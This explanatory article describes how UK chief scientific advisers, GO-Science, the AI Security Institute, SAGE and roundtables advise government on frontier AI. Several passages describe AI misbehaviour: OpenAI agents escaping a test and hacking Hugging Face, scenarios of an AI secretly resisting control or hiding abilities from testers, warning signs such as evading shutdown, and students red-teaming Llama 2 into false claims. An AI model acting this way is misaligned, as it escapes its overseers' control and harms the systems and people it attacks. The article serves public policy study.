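# How scientists advise governments on frontier AI: chief scientific advisers, researchers and the limits of expertise

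## Who gives the British government scientific advice on frontier AI?

The British government gets scientific advice on frontier AI from a chief scientific adviser and her office, a state research institute that tests AI models, advisers around the Prime Minister, and academics and learned societies outside government. This advice covers what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how sure anyone can be about either. Parliament questions ministers about how they use it. The specialist AI bodies date from 2023 or later, and Andy Burnham reorganised them within days of becoming Prime Minister in July 2026.

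A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays is not general-purpose, so it does not qualify. Models fall behind the frontier quickly, and GPT-4, which was a frontier model in 2023, is far behind by late 2026.

Governments need scientific advice on frontier AI because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. A developer trains a language model to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, adjusts it with further training, and then runs experiments to find out what it has learned. British officials admitted in the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* of 2023 that the models' capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess". Interpreting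 the experiments also takes expertise. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but cannot rule out that it has more. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and an official with no technical training could easily mistake the failure for evidence that the model lacks the ability. Developers also hold most of the data, and they know how they trained a model and what their own tests found before anyone outside does.

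### Evidence, advice and decision

Evidence is what someone found, advice is what the finding means for a choice, and a decision is what ministers then do. Suppose government testers have a new model try to break into a mock hospital network a hundred times, and it succeeds thirty times. That count, with the details of how they ran the test, is evidence. A scientist might then advise a minister that criminals with little training could soon do the same to real hospitals, that a month's warning would let hospitals repair the most common weaknesses, and that thirty is probably an underestimate. The minister might decide to ask the developer to delay the model's release, to pay for better hospital defences, or to do nothing because the money is needed elsewhere. That decision depends on costs, law and competing priorities that the test did not measure.

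In practice the boundaries are less clear. The choice to test hospital networks rather than, say, laboratory work with viruses reflects a view about which harms matter. Advisers also judge how uncertain the results are, which a number alone does not show. Dame Angela McLean, in *Bring science and engineering in early* (2026), an article for civil servants, wrote that government scientists and engineers help everyone to separate established knowledge from open questions, and to say in advance "what would change our minds". A minister is least likely to learn the last of these from a table of test results.

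### The chief scientific adviser and her network

McLean is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science. Harold Wilson's government created the post in 1966 for the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. The holder reports to the Prime Minister and to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains in *Government chief scientific adviser* that no statute defines the job, whereas the chief medical officer's role has a legal basis. A GCSA's influence therefore depends a good deal on access and on whether ministers want to listen. The government page *Government Chief Scientific Adviser* describes the post as covering both "proactive and demand-led" advice, so she can raise a subject that no minister has asked about.

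Angela McLean became the government's chief scientific adviser in April 2023, and the science conference Falling Walls, in *Angela McLean*, lists her under that title among its speakers for 2026. She is a mathematical biologist who studied how infections spread, and was previously chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. AI is not her field, which is normal for the post. Sir John Beddington, who held it from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion", as quoted by the Institute for Government. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports her by preparing evidence papers, scenarios and advice. GO-Science has some autonomy but is part of a host department, in recent years the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham has since abolished.

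McLean also coordinates the departmental chief scientific advisers. Most ministries have one, as do the three devolved governments and bodies such as the Met Office, and the whole group meets weekly. Departmental advisers consider AI in relation to their own department's work. Professor Sarah Sharples, for example, advised the Department for Transport from July 2021 to October 2025. According to the official notice *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026), she has since joined that council, an independent board that McLean co-chairs and that advises the Prime Minister on questions affecting several departments. More than 70 scientific committees across government also advise on narrower subjects, from the misuse of drugs to emergencies.

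In a crisis the GCSA and the chief medical officer co-chair the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). It gives one coordinated body of scientific advice to COBR, the meeting of ministers and officials that runs the government's emergency response. SAGE has no fixed membership; the chairs pick experts to suit the event, and the GCSA can call a precautionary meeting before COBR has met. When an emergency touches national security, as the nerve agent attack in Salisbury did in 2018, the GCSA can consult only people with the necessary clearance. A serious AI-enabled attack might well fall under the same restriction, which could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, many of whom work for private companies or universities.

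### A research institute inside government, 2023 to 2025

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's network can gather and weigh what others know, but it was poorly suited to finding out what a new model could do, which takes machine-learning researchers, computing power and access to the model. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It focused mainly on systems that could threaten public safety or global security.

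The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) shows who the government thought it needed. The Oxford academic Yarin Gal became research director. The external advisory board included AI researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a senior doctor. Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, was also a member and linked the board to the older network. Members sat as individuals and had to disclose conflicts of interest. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised "deep access" to their models, but three years later the House of Commons committee on science was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments from the companies were enough.

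Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks the institute would study, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office. Kyle insisted that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that security had been the focus from the start. Both may be right about the research programme, but the rest of government would now have to take questions about bias,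 such as discriminatory hiring software, to other advisers.

"Security" also covered the more speculative danger that models themselves might act against human wishes. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio chairs, for the possibility that risk could come from the models as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute now lists risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse. It also warns that it cannot publish all its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the evidence behind its advice.

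AISI's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026).

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham took over from Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, which had been responsible for science policy, AI policy and AISI. Most of it went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham also made Kanishka Narayan the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* (2026).

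That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which has little in common with Hogarth's 2023 taskforce except the name. Hogarth's began as a research team, while the new one is meant to direct the government's AI strategy, spread the use of AI through public services and raise growth. The Cabinet Office named the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce as a model in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The AI Taskforce's chair, Lord (Patrick) Vallance, was GCSA from 2018 to 2023 and then science minister. He reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce reports to Narayan, who leads it politically, and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. The senior official in charge is Ollie Ilott, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

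As chair of the AI Taskforce, Vallance has a programme to deliver. His old job as GCSA, which McLean now holds, was to give the government independent advice, including advice it didn't want. The two roles are easy to confuse because he has held both. He can bring a scientist's judgement to the programme, but if he and McLean disagreed about a risk, only she would be speaking from a post with no stake in the programme.

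Several people close to the old arrangement disliked the change. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). The Institute for Government judged that DSIT was a rare example of a well-planned department because it brought related subjects together. After the split, the science minister is responsible for research, life sciences, quantum technology and engineering biology, but not AI, according to the official profile *Chris McDonald MP*.

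The argument for the move is that it put AISI much closer to the Prime Minister, who makes the decisions, and one episode supports it. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that they believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had the letter published that afternoon, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line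 in the sand* (2026). Few scientific findings reach a Prime Minister and then the public within two days. A drawback of this closeness is that AISI now belongs to the part of government charged with getting AI into use quickly.

The post of Prime Minister's adviser on AI has been hard to keep filled. The adviser is a personal appointment and has more access than an outside scientist but less formal independence than the GCSA. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, took the job in August 2025. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she divided her time between Downing Street and the institute and reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office promised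 a successor "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham was still looking for one on 22 October, when EconoTimes relayed a Guardian report in *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The new adviser is to cover jobs and public services as well as frontier AI.

| Post or body | Who, as of early December 2026 | Answers to |
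|---|---|---|
| Government Chief Scientific Adviser, head of GO-Science | Dame Angela McLean | Cabinet Secretary and Prime Minister |
| AI Security Institute | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors; Ian Hogarth, chair (as of July); Jade Leung, vice-chair | Cabinet Office |
| AI Taskforce | Lord Vallance, chair; Ollie Ilott, director general | Vallance to the Prime Minister; the Taskforce to the AI minister and Cabinet Secretary |
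| Minister for AI | Kanishka Narayan | Prime Minister |
| Prime Minister's adviser on AI | Vacant at the last report, 22 October | Prime Minister |

### Learned societies and Parliament

The learned societies, which are self-governing bodies of elected scientists and engineers, stand outside this chain of command. The most prominent is the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The societies can convene experts, publish reviews and criticise ministers, who are free to ignore them. Pharmaphorum reported in *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department* (2026) that when Burnham abolished DSIT, the Royal Society's president, Sir Paul Nurse, warned that science must not become a "junior partner" in the new business department. Officials inside the department could not easily have said this in public.

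Parliamentary committees also take evidence from scientists, but they use it mainly to make ministers explain themselves. On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the letter, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the government had concluded from the incident, whether the rules for reporting such events were adequate, and how confident ministers were in the companies' own safety tests. She gave Narayan two weeks to answer and said she would publish his reply.

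Onwurah also asked about the advisers themselves. Clifford had taken a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him sit out particular discussions.

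## What can a chief scientific adviser do about frontier AI?

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser can tell ministers privately what the evidence means, commission papers and scenarios, consult the advisers in other departments, challenge weak evidence and bring scientists together in an emergency. She cannot test a frontier model herself or make a company hand over its data. Outsiders can compare her office's published papers and scenarios on AI with what happened afterwards, but most of her other work is harder to see.

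### Private advice, colleagues and questions

Private advice leaves little public record, and some of the work on AI is secret. On 28 November 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit, Dame Angela McLean told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that work on what malicious people might do with AI was continuing "behind wires" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She did name one piece of advice that officials had taken up. The Council for Science and Technology had advised on making use of public data, and DSIT had turned that advice into a strand of its own work. One aim was to avoid selling valuable data to AI developers too cheaply.

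An adviser who is not an AI specialist depends on colleagues. When GO-Science studied frontier AI in 2023, it consulted the chief scientific adviser for national security and officials from 18 public bodies, including the Treasury and the Food Standards Agency. McLean told the peers that she suggested experts to the AI Safety Institute and pressed her counterparts abroad to join the panel for what became the International AI Safety Report. She represented Britain on that panel, and she also meets companies and academics at roundtables.

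A chief scientific adviser can question other people's evidence without special knowledge of AI. McLean told the committee that someone had recently shown her an experiment in which every treatment was different and none was repeated. Without repeats, nobody can separate the effect of a treatment from chance. She spotted the flaw because she had spent years teaching science, and she wanted more senior civil servants who could do the same. Checking for repeats matters for AI because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single demonstration gives little idea of how often the model would succeed.

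### The October 2023 paper

GO-Science prepared *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) between April and September of that year by reading the research and consulting more than 50 experts. It came out just before the Bletchley summit as an annex to the government's main discussion paper, and both are still on DSIT's *Frontier AI* page. McLean described the main paper to the Lords as a kind of call to arms. She called the annex "honest brokerage", meaning her staff had tried to lay out the range of expert opinion without taking a side.

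The models of 2023 regularly made errors and could not check their own work. AutoGPT, an early program that made a model pursue a goal by itself, often got stuck in a loop. GO-Science was almost certain that models would improve over the next few years, but could not say which abilities would arrive or when. Some experts it consulted expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, to arrive between 2025 and 2070, while others thought it never would. GO-Science noted that many who thought AGI was close had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not inspect the models. It advised policymakers to look at what a model could do and how people used it, and to worry less about whether it counted as AGI. This was good advice, because a model can help someone attack a bank even if it is poor at other things.

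On existential risk, by which it meant human extinction or the collapse of society, GO-Science concluded in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* that there was too little evidence to rule it out. Many experts thought it highly unlikely. For such a disaster to happen, an AI system would have to gain control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and also defeat people's attempts to stop it. GO-Science described three routes:

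- An autonomous system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model runs many vital systems, which then fail together.
- People gradually hand over control of systems that they no longer understand, until they cannot take it back.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak finding, because it fits a chance of one in ten as well as one in a million, and GO-Science gave no probability. Its list of warning signs was more useful. The list included an AI's ability to evade shutdown, improve itself, and behave differently in training and in real use. But no agreed tests for these abilities existed in 2023, so officials had no reliable way to detect them. GO-Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), was firmer. One of its main findings was that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments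 did not intervene.

Outside scientists gave the 2023 papers a mixed reception. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected their comments, many of them about Rishi Sunak's speech of the same day or the main discussion paper. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, whom GO-Science had consulted, thought the reports summarised the research well but wanted more academics from language technology and social science involved. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham said the risks were not over-hyped and that governments could not afford to wait for evidence of harm. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to see attention to near-term risks, but called the neglect of AI's environmental impact, which GO-Science had mentioned only briefly, "a huge oversight".

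Mike Cook of King's College London saw the influence of private companies in the government's messages. Seven of the 50 people thanked by name in GO-Science's paper worked at Google DeepMind, which lends his view some support. But most of the others came from universities and public bodies, and GO-Science had good reason to ask the people building the next models what those models might do.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made the most reassuring argument, but it has not held up. His team's research suggested that language models had no hidden reasoning abilities that would emerge as they grew, so he argued that people could use them without fear of dangerous surprises. He was partly right about size, because GO-Science reported in 2026 that the largest recent gains had come from further training after a model's initial training. But models now work through problems in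 steps before answering, and in 2025 some crossed thresholds for the risk of severe misuse.

### Five futures for 2030

The 2023 paper also contained five scenarios, which are stories about how AI might develop by 2030. Officials can try out a policy against each one and see where it fails. GO-Science built them in four steps:

1. It picked five factors that were both important and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.
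2. It defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor, which made 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
3. It checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense. Thirteen were left, and experts voted for the five that they found most varied and informative.
4. It wrote a story for each of the five.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) gave each future a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every factor.

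| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A few firms' systems automate many jobs | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers, with widespread crime and fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
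| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One company's system may be AGI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Slow progress and bored investors | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

All five scenarios are uncomfortable, because GO-Science left out anything the British government might do to improve matters. It also left out mostly pleasant futures, which would not test a policy very hard. McLean's team first tried the scenarios on permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, four days before she spoke to the Lords. She thought the Wild West scenario had probably challenged them most. One participant said the market would sort it out, while another thought regulators would have to build AIs to regulate the AIs.

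The AI Disappoints scenario, in which the AI of 2030 still struggles with tasks that take several steps, looks least like the world of December 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. GO-Science cited METR's figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

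Parts of the other scenarios have come true early. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents hijack other people's data and computers in pursuit of a goal, after a breakthrough by open-source developers in the late 2020s. The Hugging Face hack happened sooner, in July 2026, and the agents belonged to a leading company, OpenAI. GO-Science also underestimated China. In 2023 it named four Western companies as leaders and Amazon and Apple as possible challengers, but its 2026 list of leading developers included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The Wild West scenario did include advanced models from authoritarian states, which shows one advantage of writing several scenarios instead of a single forecast.

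Safety scored poorly only in the two futures where access was wide. It scored 4 or 5 whenever a few companies controlled AI, although the Knife's Edge story did mention that a system might hide its abilities from testers. A policymaker using the scores could easily have concluded that leaving AI under the control of a few companies would make it safe. But AISI's November 2026 warning about present safety techniques applies to leading companies as much as to anyone else.

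GO-Science had corrected this by June 2026, when it published the update with AISI and DSIT. The new scenario closest to Knife's Edge is Take-Off, which has a safety score of 1. In it, a partnership of American companies and government runs an AI that secretly resists human control. The update also separates job losses from the use of AI, bringing the number of factors to six. It adds a more hopeful future in which AI mostly helps workers. Even its slowest scenario assumes AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

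GO-Science still declined to say how likely each future was, which left that judgement to the officials who use the scenarios. The health department assumed high capability and planned with only three of the five, leaving out both futures in which progress slows. That may well have been sensible, but it was a judgement about probability made by a department that knows less about AI than GO-Science does.

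GO-Science was also slow to publish. It dated its full report on the first scenarios January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025. Until then, outsiders had only the shorter versions in the October 2023 paper. The length of task that AI models can handle doubles within months, so a 15-month delay makes outside criticism much less useful.

### What McLean would not claim

McLean told the Lords that the government was in "a pretty good place on identifying risks". She was less happy with what it was doing about misinformation before the next general election. She said researchers could measure misinformation fairly well but were not very good at measuring the models' accuracy.

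Baroness Fraser asked whether Britain had warning indicators for the worst AI risks, as it does for pandemics. McLean said it could not have them yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between the present and a catastrophe. She could explain in detail how a swine flu case reported the day before might grow into a pandemic, and officials could watch for each step. She also compared AI with medicines, which researchers test in the laboratory, then on animals and then on a few people. The AI Safety Institute still had to invent equivalent stages for AI.

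She was equally direct about the limits of her knowledge. When a peer asked whether public data would be enough to train models, she said the question was beyond her expertise. She did not know whether the government's promised central unit for AI risk existed, and referred the committee to the minister. She also said the government had published a risk register for language models, but a note to the transcript later corrected this, as DSIT was only planning to publish one in 2024. Her caution about the science was reasonable. It is more worrying that the government's chief scientist was unsure which parts of its system for managing AI risk were in place.

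McLean saw it as her job to make sure ministers heard a broad range of opinion, from people who feared terrible outcomes to people who saw no way they could happen. She warned the Communications and Digital Committee not to assume that companies were on one side and universities on the other. She thought that opinions varied so widely partly because there was "not that much evidence", and that the next generation of models would settle some of the arguments.

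Fraser had already raised a problem with this approach when she asked what position the government should take once an adviser has explained both sides. Honest brokerage stops an adviser from making ministers' political choices for them, but they still need to know which side has the better evidence. McLean did make one recommendation, a public campaign to show voters how misinformation works, and asked the peers to treat it as her personal opinion.

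### Would SAGE work in an AI emergency?

SAGE is the GCSA's main tool in an emergency. Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), it works like this:

1. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, after consulting the Cabinet Office and the department in charge of that kind of emergency. COBR can then activate SAGE. A precautionary meeting called by the GCSA does not have to wait for COBR.
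2. GO-Science normally provides the secretariat, which finds the experts. For a known risk, it and the lead department should have likely names ready. They should choose the most suitable people, who may be harder to reach than others.
3. Sub-groups do separate pieces of work, such as modelling, and SAGE reviews the results.
4. SAGE advises on how the emergency might develop and what could reduce the harm. It also explains how far experts agree and why they are uncertain.
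5. The GCSA usually presents this advice to ministers at COBR, including views from fields other than her own. SAGE typically meets first, according to the UK government's *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020).
6. The secretariat writes minutes, and the chair checks that they are technically accurate. The secretariat then publishes them, but may remove material on national security, policy development or individuals. A sub-group with security clearance can meet without publishing its conclusions.
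7. SAGE normally stands down when ministers no longer have cross-government decisions to make, and officials then review how it performed.

Some of SAGE's features would suit an AI emergency. An attack by AI agents could hit hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and SAGE exists to give several departments the same advice. Its members can come from industry, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. An existing expert group can become a sub-group, so AISI's testers could join without anyone setting up a new body.

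In an AI emergency, SAGE's main problem would be getting data. It can analyse existing data, review research and commission more research. But it would probably most need a company's records of what its agents did, the company's own test results and the model itself. SAGE gives advice and has no power to demand any of these. Company scientists could take part, but they would be assessing their employer's product during a crisis that might ruin the company.

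SAGE has coped with missing data before, when it met in 2011 over the nuclear accident at Fukushima. The reactors and most of the instruments were in Japan, but physicists understood reactors well and could measure radiation from a distance. McLean told the Lords that scientists could describe every step in the use of nuclear physics with an equation, but could not do this for AI. If an AI company withheld its records, SAGE would have much less other information to rely on.

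Speed could be another difficulty. The UK government admits in its guidance that eminent experts are hard to assemble quickly, and software agents can spread an attack within hours. It would help to agree in advance which experts would come and which records companies would share.

No SAGE meeting for an AI emergency has been confirmed. The guidance names five past activations: the Covid-19 and swine flu pandemics, Fukushima, the 2010 volcanic ash cloud and the Salisbury poisoning. A meeting on AI could still have taken place, because the list dates from December 2024 and gives only examples, and a closed sub-group could have met without publishing anything.

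### What the office lacks

AISI has the job of testing models and the budget for it. GO-Science built both sets of scenarios from reading, workshops and expert review, and relied on others for measurements. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* acknowledged this disadvantage, saying that the capabilities of models in development would remain hard to monitor for people without access to them. Even in an emergency, the GCSA could not simply order new experiments, because a department has to authorise new research for SAGE and consider how to pay for it. Many of SAGE's experts also give their time out of goodwill.

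The GCSA has no legal power to make a company reveal its test results, because the post has no basis in statute. She can ask, or try to persuade ministers to use whatever powers they have, but persuading them takes time and they have little to spare. When a peer asked McLean whether senior civil servants were open to scientific advice, she replied, "So long as the problem is not too difficult." The officials who discussed her scenarios freely did so at an event where they could put the day's problems aside.

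She now also competes for attention with the AI Taskforce and AISI. GO-Science published its scenario of an AI resisting human control in June 2026, but the warning that Burnham read to MPs in November came from AISI, which had a testing programme and much more direct access to him.

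## What do government roundtables with scientists achieve?

Government roundtables on AI gather questions and opinions quickly and introduce officials to experts they may need later. They rarely produce new evidence or settle a disagreement, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a minister did anything differently afterwards. A roundtable is a short meeting of invited officials, scientists or companies, usually without a vote. Britain held at least a dozen on AI in 2023, most of them at the Bletchley summit. Public records show far fewer since then, and the King hosted the best-known AI meetings of 2026.

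### How a roundtable works

The host of a roundtable chooses its questions, which shapes much of what the experts conclude. In October 2023 St George's House, a meeting centre in Windsor Castle, held a two-day consultation on the threats and opportunities of AI. It was not a government event, but its organisers were unusually open about how they framed it. According to St George's House's *AI* (2023), they set up working groups on misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and lawmaking, and deliberately left out existential risk and bias. A minister reading the report would therefore not learn whether the experts feared human extinction.

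The host also chooses the guests, a few of whom usually speak before a general discussion. For example, the Foundation of Science and Technology's *Global AI Governance and Generative AI Round table* (2024) had four opening speakers. Time is short, and if twenty people share an hour equally, each gets three minutes.

Many roundtables use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Adam Russell, a social scientist at the University of Southern California who attended the Bletchley summit, kept to the Rule when he spoke to McQuiston (2023), in *Beyond ChatGPT*. Without attributing any remarks, he described a tension he had heard at the summit, that companies build and release AI much faster than researchers can study its risks.

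After a roundtable, the chair or an official writes a summary. Officials might use it in a speech or a policy paper, or ask one of the participants for more advice. They can also ignore it, since nobody has to tell the participants what happened to their suggestions.

### Downing Street and the Royal Society, 2023

A Downing Street roundtable in 2023 shows how much the guest list matters. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, hosted it, and Dame Angela McLean attended. Smith's department named everyone present in a press release of 2 June, *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*. Apart from McLean and two ministers, the guests were 16 company representatives and Matt Clifford of the research funder ARIA. Nobody came from a university or from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

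The meeting's first theme was the risks and opportunities of AI and the guardrails it needed. But the discussion points in the press release are mostly what growing businesses would ask for: open datasets, regional centres to connect small firms with researchers, and easier access to capital. The guests also discussed keeping regulation proportionate. The guest list made sense for discussing industrial policy but was poorly suited to finding out what could go wrong with frontier models.

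The Royal Society brought in many more scientists on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, for an invitation-only workshop with DSIT. Senior scientists from universities and industry looked for AI risks across their fields. The organisers promised in the Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* (2023) that the results would shape discussions at the summit and feed into a report of their own.

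Sir Adrian Smith, then the Society's president, wrote afterwards that the participants had identified near-term risks and considered how likely they were, and that this had informed the Bletchley discussions. He did not name the risks or give the scientists' estimates of their likelihood, so readers could not check the forecasts later. He also worried that hype about existential risk would distract people from privacy, bias and misinformation. The emphasis on near-term risks may have come from the scientists, but their host also thought those risks important.

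That afternoon 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science red teamed Llama 2, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Meta had released the language model for anyone to download. In less than two hours the students got the model to produce false and misleading scientific claims, according to the Royal Society's *Post-graduate science students break Large Language Model guardrails* (2023). TIME reported that Meta had sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

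The students produced the day's more definite result by showing that Llama 2's safeguards failed while Meta, which could improve them, was watching. Meta's promise does not prove that it fixed anything, and better safeguards in a later model would not have changed the copies of Llama 2 that people already had. The Royal Society took seven months to publish its note on the exercise, *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024).

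### The Bletchley programme

The Royal Society workshop was one of 24 events that the government and its partners held before the summit. The partners included the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the technology trade body techUK. Hundreds of people took part, and ministers attended most of the events.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), their summary of this exercise, UK government officials were frank about its weaknesses. Participants did not have to give evidence for their views, and nobody checked whether the others agreed. The summary could include a view that only one person had expressed. Some participants, for instance, thought open-source AI could give Britain a competitive advantage, but the summary does not show whether that was two people or half the room.

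The most useful conclusion in the summary was that the world's evidence on AI needed a single assessment. Officials saw this need because participants disagreed so much about AI's abilities and risks, and they thought Britain was well placed to lead the work. On 2 November, ministers at Bletchley called a "State of the Science" report an important first step and asked countries to nominate experts to its advisory panel, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The project became the International AI Safety Report.

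The roundtables appear to have changed policy, but the dates make this less certain. Rishi Sunak had already proposed the panel and the report in a speech on 26 October, five days before officials finished their summary. The earlier events may have helped persuade him, or officials may have picked out the comments that supported what he had already decided to do.

The first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do. The chairs included ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK government discussed the main points with each chair and published them the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

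Participants in the roundtable on loss of control thought the models of 2023 were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. They expected future models to need less prompting and handle long plans better. Like GO-Science, they could not rule out an existential threat. They also thought it might be appropriate to restrict some frontier development, or potentially even to pause it.

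It was remarkable to record support for a pause at a summit where the leading companies were present. But a minister who wanted to act on it would need to know how many people had supported a pause and whether any of them worked for those companies. The summary gives no names or numbers, and several of the chairs' summaries use "we" throughout, as if everybody had agreed.

McLean chaired the roundtable on what scientists should do. Participants wanted new kinds of model that are safe by design, with off switches that nobody can remove. They thought companies should have to prove that their models are safe, and that scientists should design the tests. They also wanted open and closed release to be debated, "but not too heatedly". They promised to compile a list of open research questions, but the summary doesn't include a deadline or the name of anyone responsible for compiling it.

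Several academics thought the summit's scope was too narrow. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) that the summit would not deal with the policies people cared about, such as teaching them to use AI and giving regulators more capacity. Four national academies said afterwards, in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, that AI was "not solely a technical matter". The government could fairly reply that a two-day meeting needed a limited subject. It had also heard about bias and jobs at the earlier events, but left most of that out of the summit.

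### The King's two meetings in 2026

King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026 and asked them what principles should guide AI development. A minister would have found it hard to assemble the same guests. They included Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also attended. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή* reported that a Vatican adviser on AI and the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance were there too.

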